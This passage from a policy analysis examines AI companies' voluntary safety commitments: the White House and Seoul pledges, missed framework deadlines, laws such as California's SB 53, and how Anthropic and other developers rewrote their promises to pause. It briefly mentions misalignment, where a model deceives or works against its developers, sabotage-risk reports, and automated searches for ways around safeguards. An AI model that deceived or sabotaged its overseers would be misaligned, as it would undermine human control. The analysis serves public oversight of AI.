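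Other practices appeared later. In autumn 2023, Google and Microsoft began to reward people who found flaws in their AI systems. Google announced its rewards in a post called *Acting on our commitment to safe and secure AI*, so the commitment may have influenced the decision, or at least been useful publicity. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, a new government body, access to their models before and after release.

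However, the companies had other reasons to do these things. President Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023, Britain held its AI Safety Summit days later, and the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. Microsoft earned its points for protecting model weights with a document it had prepared for the British summit. It might have published the same document without the White House commitments.

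To separate the effect of signing from these other pressures, a researcher would need to score signatories and non-signatories in mid-2023 and again at the end of 2024, much as Sastry and colleagues compared banks inside and outside the climate alliance. Wang and colleagues scored only signatories, and only once, so they cannot make this comparison.

Suitable non-signatories would also be hard to find, since most leading American developers signed. The French company Mistral AI and Elon Musk's xAI did not, but xAI was founded only in 2023 and had few earlier practices to compare. Apple offers another possible test because it signed in July 2024, a year after the first group. If signing matters, Apple's practices should have improved more after that date than those of companies that had already signed, although a single company could improve for many other reasons.

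Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories should in future publish a report six months after making a promise, partly to clarify what they changed because of it. This would help, though a company has an incentive to credit the promise with improvements it had already planned.

### After the change of administration

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, but Wang and colleagues note that the companies' promises stayed in place. No company had to withdraw, because the promises were not part of any law or order that the new president could cancel. However, the administration that had asked for them was gone, along with its stated intention to keep reminding companies of their responsibilities.

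The scores cannot show whether this made a difference, because the evidence stops three weeks before Trump took office. Some points also depended on the AI Safety Institute. Every company earned one by joining the institute's consortium, and OpenAI and Anthropic each earned another through their agreements with it. In June 2025 the new administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI, grades several of the same companies in its own index, but on their general safety practices rather than on whether they kept these eight promises.

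Wang and colleagues published their search scripts and the reasons for every score, so other researchers could score the companies again on the same 30 questions. They would have to require recent evidence, because otherwise a 2023 blog post about a red team would still earn the point even if the company had since disbanded the team.

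## The 2024 Seoul commitments: missed deadlines and the move into law

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised the British and South Korean governments that each would publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. This promise was easier to check than most of the White House commitments, because anyone could look for the framework on a company's website when the deadline arrived.

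The sixteen included most of the leading American developers, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, from China. Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI joined days before the Paris summit (MLex, 2025).

### What the companies promised

The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), committed each company to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would become intolerable, and to explain how it chose them. The company would also describe the safeguards that would keep its models below those thresholds. If no safeguards could do so, it would "in the extreme" not develop or deploy the model. It would be open about how it carried out these commitments, and would explain "how, if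 at all" governments and other outsiders helped to assess its models.

A company that kept the promise not to deploy might have to abandon an expensive model. But each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether a model had crossed them. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations agreed at Seoul to develop shared thresholds, which would have given outsiders a common standard. Companies' published frameworks still use their own thresholds.

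Other terms were loose too. Companies could withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. The promises also covered only "frontier" models, meaning those that match or exceed the most advanced ones. In 2025 OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's own o3 and o4-mini did better on many tests (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). That argument is defensible under the Seoul definition, but it would exempt almost every model except the very best, including some more capable than anything available a year earlier.

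The companies also reserved the right to change their approach as long as they published their reasons. A company could therefore drop much of what its framework had promised and still claim to be keeping the Seoul commitments.

### Who met the deadline

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, lists published frameworks from twelve of the twenty signatories.

| Record | Signatories |
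|---|---|
| Published by the Paris summit | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI |
| Published late | Nvidia, xAI |
| Published something related, but no framework for severe risks | IBM, Samsung |
| Published no framework | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

The last two rows come from METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. IBM summarised its existing practices, and Samsung wrote a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) also counts eight signatories that failed to honour the commitment, including all three Chinese ones.

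The deadline probably prompted some companies to publish frameworks. METR's August 2024 review of existing frameworks covered three, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By March 2025 there were twelve, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Some companies may have been preparing for European regulation anyway, but that would not explain why so many published in the days before the Paris summit. In December 2025 METR still counted twelve. The deadline seems to have prompted the companies that were willing to publish, and once it had passed without consequences, the others had little reason to hurry.

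The count appears not to have changed in 2026. Williams and Freund also count twelve companies with a published framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to early June, lists Z.ai and Mistral as signatories without one, but it does not cover the other six companies on METR's list.

Even deciding whether a company had published its framework took some judgement. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) recorded Z.ai's framework as published. METR disagreed, and the institute's 2026 index now matches METR's assessment.

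The Chinese signatories did face some oversight. Zhang and colleagues describe Chinese rules that require companies to pass a security assessment before releasing many public-facing models. Seventeen Chinese companies also signed a domestic set of safety commitments in December 2024. But these rules mostly concern harmful content and ordinary security, so they are a poor substitute for thresholds on severe risks. Chinese regulation also doesn't explain why Mistral and Inflection published nothing.

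### Whether companies follow what they published

A company could meet the deadline with a document that left out much of what it had promised at Seoul. In February 2025, The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, found that ten of the original sixteen signatories had not fulfilled every part of the commitment, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*. Meta was one of the ten, although it had published a framework on time. Anthropic received the best grade, a B-.

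METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), updated that December, reports that nine of the twelve frameworks set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine gave conditions for halting deployment and eight gave conditions for halting development. Only six had all three: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Cohere's had none. So fewer than a third of the twenty signatories had written down the central promises they made at Seoul, and some of those six have since weakened them.

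Many of the provisions are also too vague to check. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored all twelve frameworks and concluded that it was difficult to determine whether companies had kept their commitments. A company that matched the best of its peers on every point would score 54 percent, three times the median, which is therefore about 18 percent.

Evidence on whether companies follow their frameworks comes largely from the companies themselves. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index lists Anthropic and Meta as having put most of their frameworks into practice, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still working on it. The entry for Anthropic explicitly relies on the company's answer to a survey. xAI said in the institute's 2025 survey that it had substantially implemented its framework, but it did not respond in 2026. The institute's reviewers found no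 procedure connecting xAI's thresholds to its decisions to release models, which would mean that its framework could not have stopped a release.

### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and called it the company's most capable model. It did not publish a model card, which describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, later published by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI, gives a timeline. On 3 April a Google executive told the news site TechCrunch that there was no card because the release was "experimental". On 9 April Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported that the omission appeared to break promises made to the White House and at Seoul. Google told Fortune that it had tested the model before release,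 but would not say whether the British government's AI Security Institute had taken part.

Google published a six-page card on 16 April with no mention of outside testing. Twelve days later it added that "third party external testers" had been involved, without naming them. It published a longer report in June.

In PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to the head of Google DeepMind, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google on 29 August of breaking its word. The letter now has 63 signatories, including members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. PauseAI's volunteers had emailed their representatives to ask them to sign. The signatories relied on the promises to test models "before deploying" them, to provide public transparency and, above all, to explain how outsiders such as governments took part. They rejected the excuse that the model was experimental,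 arguing that a model anyone can use on the internet has been deployed "in every meaningful sense".

Google replied to Nolan that it was keeping its public commitments and that its models underwent rigorous checks by the AI Security Institute and other outside testers, "and Gemini 2.5 is no exception". But it told TIME it had shared the model with the institute only after releasing it, so the institute's tests could not have influenced the decision to release.

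The accusation is partly right. The Seoul text sets no deadline for companies to report on a new model, so a three-week delay did not clearly break it. It also did not require Google to give the British government early access. Companies promised to consider outside tests "as appropriate", and the text singles out the governments of the countries where companies have their headquarters, which for Google is the United States. Google's refusal to say whether a government had tested the model is harder to defend, because it had promised to explain that. It gave this information about five months after the release, and only when journalists asked about the letter.

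The dispute brought Google some bad publicity but few other consequences, and the company kept the model on the market throughout. By Kratochwil and Ruggie's standard, the norm still had some force, because outsiders demanded an explanation and Google offered one instead of denying that it owed them any.

### xAI's unfinished framework

xAI met the Paris deadline with a draft, which METR still labelled as such in March. The draft itself promised a revised version within three months. The version that replaced it is dated 20 August 2025 in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), more than six months after the Paris summit and over three months after xAI's own deadline. In the meantime xAI had released Grok 4, then its most powerful model.

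xAI had promised to demonstrate, "by publishing a safety framework", how it had met its commitments. A draft arguably counts as a publication, but it cannot show how a company manages its risks if the company has not yet adopted it. The Midas Project listed xAI among the companies that had fallen short. xAI does not seem to have explained the delay publicly, and it is hard to find any consequences for the company. Its lapse was clearer than Google's, yet parliamentarians wrote no comparable letter about it. Critics may have expected less of xAI, or may have thought Google was more likely to listen to British politicians because its AI headquarters is in London.

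### Why nobody declared a breach

The Seoul text created no body to investigate complaints and gave the host governments no power to expel a signatory. Even the Net-Zero Banking Alliance had a steering group that could remove a bank from its list. A British minister who thought Google had broken its promise could have said so, but only as an opinion.

In July 2025 a member of parliament asked what assessment the government had made of Google's compliance over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025) records the answer from Feryal Clark, a minister in the technology department. She said the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements" and that the AI Security Institute was in discussions with the major developers. She also welcomed a framework that Google had recently published, but did not say whether Google had complied.

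The British government had also changed since the Seoul summit, which the Conservatives hosted before losing power in July 2024. Labour promised a law on the most advanced models but had not produced one when Ritchie and colleagues wrote in 2025. They describe a government trying to balance growth with safety, and quote the technology secretary, who wrote in the introduction to its January 2025 AI plan of Britain shaping the AI revolution "rather than wait to see how it shapes us". The AI Security Institute also needs developers' cooperation to test their models, which gives ministers a reason to avoid quarrels with them. None of this proves that ministers held back for that reason. The terms were loose enough that an official might honestly have concluded that Google's conduct was disappointing but allowed.

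The other signatories did not formally accuse anyone either. A company that complained about Google's model card would have invited questions about its own. Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as brief, as Nolan points out, and eight signatories had no framework. Chemical makers had similar reasons to avoid judging each other under Responsible Care.

### How the promise became law

Nobody enforced the Seoul commitments, but legislators were turning part of them into law. Holden Karnofsky, whom Zhang and colleagues cite, had suggested that voluntary frameworks could be prototypes for regulation. Three sets of rules now draw on such frameworks.

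| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Underlying duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Framework | Publish and follow | Publish and follow | Adopt, follow and give to the EU's AI Office |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
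| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for repeat violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |

SB 53 requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, as METR quotes it. The duty to comply matters most, because a company that ignores its own framework now breaks the law. Both American states also require developers to tell the authorities within 24 hours about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. SB 53 protects employees who report violations, which should make hidden breaches more likely to be discovered.

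California's SB 53 also settles some of the arguments about Google and OpenAI. A large developer must publish a report by the day it deploys a new frontier model, and the report must say how far outside evaluators were involved. The law defines a frontier model by the amount of computation used to train it, so a developer cannot avoid reporting on one model because it has a better one.

The EU Code is formally voluntary. Developers that sign it can use it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, while others must show this another way. Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Refusing the Code differs from leaving the banks' climate alliance because Meta must still obey the Act. The Code's substantive requirements also go further than those of the American laws. Signatories must set measurable tiers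 of risk and base decisions to develop and release a model on whether its risks are acceptable. Of the three, the Code comes closest to the Seoul promise not to deploy a dangerous model.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave that decision mostly to the developer. A Californian company must describe its thresholds and safeguards and follow them, but it may choose a lenient threshold or leave out any promise to halt. It may also amend its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. Downs and colleagues would expect companies to promise less in response, since a demanding framework now brings legal risk that a vague one avoids. The evidence so far is mixed. The Future of Life Institute found that companies had published fuller frameworks as the legal deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear account of who decides.

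The laws also probably don't cover most of the companies that broke the Seoul promise. SB 53 requires only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and models above a very high computing threshold to publish a framework, and most of the eight signatories without one probably fall below one or the other. Zhang and colleagues note that generally only Congress could override the two state laws, even though President Trump issued an executive order on the subject in December 2025.

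### The first accusation under SB 53

Less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026 and had treated it as its first model with "High" capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards that its framework required at that level against misalignment, in which a model might deceive its developers or work against them.

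OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguously worded. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work by themselves over long periods, and that its tests had not shown this ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. It said it was confident it had complied with the law. Critics answered that the framework was clear, and that OpenAI should have amended it before the release if it meant something else.

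California's attorney general, who enforces the law, does not appear to have announced any action by early October 2026. The accusation is therefore unproven, but a public official can investigate it and take the company to court, which is not true of the accusation against Google. OpenAI still has little to lose, because a fine of $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company large enough for the duty to apply. Under the EU's AI Act, a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

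## The promise to pause, and how developers rewrote it

California and New York require large developers to follow their own safety frameworks but let them decide most of what the frameworks contain. The most demanding commitment a framework can include is a pause commitment, a promise to stop developing or deploying a model if adequate safeguards are not in place. Anthropic made this promise in September 2023 and removed it in February 2026. It changed the text openly, and nobody has shown that it was obliged to pause at the time, so this was an amendment rather than a breach. The Seoul commitments also allowed such a change, although they made no exception for cases where rivals were careless.

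### From a pause to a set of conditions

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally matched rising levels of model capability with increasingly strict safeguards, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). If a model was about to reach a level before the matching safeguards were ready, the company would pause. The 2023 version had a narrow exception, which Williams and Freund quote. Anthropic might loosen its own restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help to stop, but an ordinary commercial rival would not have qualified as one.

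Version 2, which took effect in October 2024, kept the promise to pause but broadened the exception, which had applied only to malicious rivals. The new competitor clause let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection. If Anthropic did so, it would invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate the risk.

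Anthropic also made smaller changes, some soon after it had found a rule inconvenient. Anthropic (2026) records on its web page about the policy that it once finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. When it admitted this in October 2024, it extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before it built models at the level below. In May 2025, about a week before it first applied its ASL-3 safeguards, it decided that they need not protect a model's weights from sophisticated insiders. Each change had a plausible reason, and none ended the promise to pause.

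In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped this language in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which separates what the company will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will maintain its ASL-3 protections, publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and keep a public list of nonbinding safety goals. The stricter measures are now recommendations to the industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

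Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could dramatically speed up the work of large research teams. The first is when Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second case, Anthropic would wait until its own safeguards were at least as good as theirs.

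Anthropic published four more versions by July 2026, and none restored the old promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) added that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. This makes clear that Anthropic remains free to pause, but a promise only to consider pausing is almost impossible to break.

### What happens when Anthropic can't tell what its rivals are doing

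Williams and Freund describe the main change as a new baseline. Under version 2, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could lower them if its rivals fell short. Under version 3, it starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if its rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | Version 2, if its own safeguards are inadequate | Version 3, if its own safeguards are inadequate |
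|---|---|---|
| None will soon have a comparable model | Pause | Delay for as long as it keeps a significant lead |
| All those with comparable models have strong safeguards | Pause | Delay until it matches them |
| One is going ahead without equivalent safeguards | May lower its own requirements | No duty to delay |
| It can't tell | Pause | No duty to delay |

If Anthropic always knew what its rivals were doing, the two versions would often lead to similar results. They differ most when it is unsure about a rival, because the promise to pause still held in that case under version 2, while under version 3 Anthropic has promised nothing. Anthropic concedes in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies, so the case in the last row of the table may be the most common.

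The condition about rivals' safeguards also becomes harder to meet as the number of rivals grows. If five competitors have comparable models and each independently has a 90 percent chance of having strong safeguards, the chance that all five do is only about 59 percent, and Anthropic would still need strong evidence about each. In June 2026, Anthropic pledged to slow down only if every rival did, which techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* criticised as a pledge "that never has to be kept".

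### The clauses of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI added a competitor clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements for that kind of risk. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are. Staying more protective than the other developer is a minimum, but a low one if that developer has almost no safeguards.

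Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 is looser. The company describes some of its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, saying they do society little good unless all the relevant developers adopt them. It also says its own adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. It doesn't say how many others would have to do so, or promise to announce a decision not to adopt the protocols.

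Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, builds the comparison with rivals into its thresholds instead of making it a separate exception. Meta promises to stop developing a model if the model would "uniquely enable" one of several catastrophic scenarios and Meta cannot sufficiently reduce the risk. If a rival's model already enables the same scenario, Meta can argue that its own does not do so uniquely. Its safeguards could then become too weak for the risk without Meta having to say that it was relaxing them.

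These documents also show that developers were making their promises conditional well before Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. If they were copying anything, it was more likely the footnote Anthropic added in October 2024. But they may instead have faced the same competition and reached the same conclusion.

### When an exception strengthens a promise

Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, explain why governments put escape clauses in trade agreements. A government cannot foresee how strongly its industries will demand protection from imports. If the agreement allows no exceptions, the government may refuse to sign, or may break the agreement when the pressure becomes extreme. With an escape clause, it can restrict imports for a time and then return to the agreement. But the clause stabilises the agreement only if using it carries a penalty, such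 as having to compensate trading partners. Governments will use the clause whenever they like if there is no penalty, and will break the agreement instead if the penalty is too heavy.

Suppose a developer gains $20 million by ignoring its promise to pause in an ordinary year, and $120 million in an emergency, when a rival threatens to take its market. Breaking the promise costs it $80 million, because its rivals then stop keeping theirs. It therefore keeps the promise in ordinary years and breaks it in an emergency. Now suppose the promise includes an exception that the developer can use without its rivals abandoning their own promises. If the exception were free, the developer would use it every year. If it cost $50 million, the developer would use it only in an emergency, gaining $70 million instead of the $40 million it would gain by breaking the promise. If it cost $100 million, using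 it in an emergency would gain the developer only $20 million, so it would break the promise instead.

OpenAI's clause comes closest to what Rosendorff and Milner recommend, because the company would have to announce publicly that it was lowering its safeguards and defend the decision. Anthropic's version 2 clause also carried some burden, since it would have required the company to campaign for regulation. Google DeepMind's and Meta's clauses impose no clear burden. Under all four clauses, the developer alone decides whether its rivals' conduct meets the condition, whereas a government that misuses a trade exception can expect its partners to challenge it.

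Unlike governments in a trade agreement, companies can also rewrite their promises alone. If an amendment costs the developer in the example only $10 million in lost trust, and its rivals do not treat it as a breach, the developer will rewrite its promise even in an ordinary year, and the design of the exception will no longer matter. Anthropic never used its competitor clause. Instead, it removed the promise in version 3.0, where it wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful rivals moved ahead, had "not yet arisen".

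### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) explained the rewrite in a post published the same day, arguing mainly that the overall risk depends on what every developer does. If Anthropic paused and others did not, the least careful developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Williams and Freund agree that the problem is real.

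However, version 2 already let Anthropic lower its safeguards in that situation. Williams and Freund answer that using the clause would have given the company a reason to argue that its contribution to the risk was small, even when it wasn't. That objection is fair, but it also partly applies to version 3, because Anthropic may still justify a release in part by comparing its risks with those of other developers' models. If it does, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, must approve the report.

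The argument also treats rivals' behaviour as fixed. In an assurance game, each developer's willingness to pause depends on whether it expects others to. When the company that invented safety frameworks announces that it won't pause alone, its rivals have less reason to think that anyone will. Williams and Freund share this worry, and add that a real pause would have been a credible warning and might have moved governments to act, unlike a report in which a developer calls the risk unacceptable and then defends the release.

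They also argue that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. Anthropic has since done more, and its chief executive proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). But thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes a complaint by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that a bill Anthropic had drafted for Congress would override significant parts of state law and make it very hard for the government to block a dangerous model.

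Anthropic's next reason is that it is often unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer show that the risk is low, but passing these tests does not show that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

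Thresholds for automating AI research have been just as hard to apply. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the next threshold, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher, but that this was becoming difficult to rule out. Two weeks later it removed that threshold, along with the promise to make a positive case for safety once a model crossed it. A sceptic could say that the company removed the threshold just as it was about to reach it. In Anthropic's favour, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, as it had promised when it launched the previous model.

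The new threshold is a doubling in the pace of AI progress. In version 3.1, Anthropic explains that if computing power and algorithmic efficiency would each normally triple in a year, a ninefold gain overall, doubling the pace would mean roughly an 81-fold gain. METR, which had access to confidential data, agreed with Anthropic in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, while most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed.

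This ambiguity does not by itself justify dropping a pause commitment. Anthropic had already responded sensibly to it by applying the safeguards whenever it was unsure. But stopping work over a mere possibility is much harder than adding filters to a chatbot, so ambiguity does make a pause commitment harder to keep. Whether a developer should keep it anyway depends on how great the danger is and whether rivals would take advantage of the pause.

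Anthropic also argued that some future safeguards may be impossible for any company to provide alone. It cited RAND, which had concluded that its highest level of security for model weights, SL5, was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. But the standard that Anthropic now mostly leaves to the industry is roughly SL4, one level lower. More importantly, a pause commitment exists for exactly the case in which a developer cannot provide adequate safeguards. A developer that can't stop a foreign government from stealing a dangerous model can still refrain from building one. The impossibility of providing safeguards alone supports Anthropic's decision only if pausing alone would do more harm than good, and that depends on the argument about rivals.

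### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, has argued that the old policy created bad incentives. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could force Anthropic to pause or adopt very expensive safeguards, so its staff had a reason to conclude that no model had crossed it. By his argument, a company should be more willing to admit danger if it loses less by doing so. Karnofsky also thinks that adequate regulation is unlikely in the near future. He says he always saw voluntary frameworks mainly as a route to regulation, and that his earlier writing on them discussed exceptions for cases where competitors were reckless.

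There is now some evidence on the prediction in the first part of this defence. On 10 November 2026, in a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold for automated research. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Under the old policy, it would have had a strong reason to wait for better evidence. But a company preparing to sell shares also has legal reasons to disclose such information, and METR had published its review five days earlier.

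Williams and Freund at first reacted rather negatively to version 3, then became more positive. They compare three options: keep the promise and pause, keep the promise and use the exception, or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last because they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company will not keep. Their argument depends on their belief that Anthropic was unlikely to pause anyway. Amodei's reply to Calvin listed the delay of Anthropic's Mythos model among costly decisions, which suggests that the company will sometimes hold back a model at its own expense. A few months' delay is much less than an indefinite pause, but if Anthropic was willing to delay a model without a promise, a promise might have made it more willing to pause.

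### Had readers been misled?

Some critics object less to the new policy than to how Anthropic had described the old one. They say that Anthropic employees repeatedly assured them the old policy was binding, and that people made career decisions based on those assurances. They argue that Anthropic never promised to pause if it always intended to reconsider once a pause became expensive.

The documents give this charge considerable support. Version 2.2 put the promise in its opening sentence and the competitor clause in a footnote. Williams and Freund think Anthropic gave the impression that the commitment was binding and failed to correct it, and Karnofsky accepts that the company was responsible for that impression. But he says he expected a new kind of policy to change fundamentally, and that he has seen few specific accounts of who promised what to whom. Anthropic had also always called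 the policy a living document.

None of this shows that anyone intended to deceive. A company can sincerely promise in 2023 to pause and find in 2026 that it doesn't want to. But the people who relied on the promise were harmed either way, and readers of Anthropic's remaining promises have good reason to check them for qualifications.

### The Summer 2026 index

Anthropic was not the only company to retreat. In the Summer 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute found that four companies had weakened or voided their pledges to pause. Seven reviewers graded nine companies for that edition using 37 indicators, and the best overall grade was a C+.

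The overall grades are a poor measure of pause commitments because they also cover many other subjects. They reflect the judgement of seven people, who relied heavily on public documents and on a survey that not every company answered. Google DeepMind objected that the 2025 edition did not take all of its safety work into account, and a company that does more than it publishes will indeed score too low. The finding about pause pledges is less vulnerable to this objection because anyone can compare two versions of a published promise. But "weakened or voided" covers both deleting a promise and adding conditions to it. The index also uses evidence only up to early June, so it leaves out what the companies did later that year.

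The count is consistent with the imitation Williams and Freund had feared, but doesn't establish it. Competition was growing for every company and the federal government had lost interest in restraint, so companies could have changed their promises for those reasons instead. A better test would be whether companies cited Anthropic's rewrite when they changed their own promises, or whether those that had modelled their frameworks most closely on Anthropic's were the quickest to change them.

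### What the promise did while it lasted

Anthropic had hoped that the old policy would force it to treat safeguards as requirements for launching new models, and it claims that the policy did make it develop better safeguards. The best example is the ASL-3 standard, which the company activated for relevant models in May 2025. To meet it, Anthropic built increasingly accurate classifiers, separate AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block material that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons.

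This is Anthropic's own account, and the company would have had reason to block such material even without a policy, since a terrorist attack carried out with Claude's help would be disastrous for its business. But under the promise, Anthropic could not release a model above the threshold until the classifiers worked, which gave it a deadline. It also applied the safeguards while unsure whether its models had crossed the threshold, although it could have used that doubt as an excuse to wait. The promise therefore probably influenced when Anthropic introduced the safeguards, and perhaps how good they were. It's less clear that Anthropic would have skipped them without the promise. Anthropic also made the promise easier to keep by narrowing the security standard that same month.

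Anthropic also credits the policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks "within a few months". OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's. Google DeepMind published its own in May 2024, eight months after Anthropic's and days before the Seoul summit, which may have influenced it as much as Anthropic's policy did. The similarity between the documents is good evidence that both companies drew on Anthropic's ideas, as American and European legislators later did. But most of what spread was the practice of publishing thresholds and safeguards. The promise to stop was rarer from the beginning and has proved easier to weaken.

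These effects don't show that the promise would have produced a pause. Anthropic built the ASL-3 safeguards at what it calls reasonable cost, so it never had to choose between pausing and breaking its promise. In Downs and colleagues' terms, the promise was fairly shallow while Anthropic kept it, and Anthropic rewrote it when it was about to become deep.

### What replaced the pause

Version 3 relies on publicity instead of the old policy's threat to stop. Anthropic has met some of its new goals, including launching ambitious research projects on security by April 2026. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October Anthropic finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards, almost three months ahead of schedule. Anthropic had been only moderately confident of succeeding, so it does not seem to have chosen this goal for being easy. However,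 Anthropic both sets these goals and judges its own progress on them.

Later amendments changed how much others could check. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers. In July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* reduced the group that sees the full reports from all regular staff with ordinary clearance to at least 200 employees, because some of the information had become too sensitive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted details could help other developers move faster. That may be true, but outsiders must largely take METR's word for its conclusions.

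The November announcement was the first real test of the new arrangement. Zinner could find it only in the stock market filing, not in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Because Anthropic has met the threshold, it must pursue its security projects, keep detailed records of its AI development, test its models' behaviour and report on all this to outside reviewers. It does not have to pause unless one of the two conditions about competitors applies, and it said only that it was "evaluating the implications". Its decision to delay training its next model, already disclosed in October, was voluntary.

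Under version 2.2, a comparable finding would have required much stronger security, roughly enough to stop a foreign government from stealing the model's weights. If it could not provide that security, Anthropic would have had to pause, use its competitor clause and defend that decision in public, or rewrite the promise. It had rewritten the promise nine months earlier, when fewer people were paying attention.

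## The 2026 pauses and the White House accord

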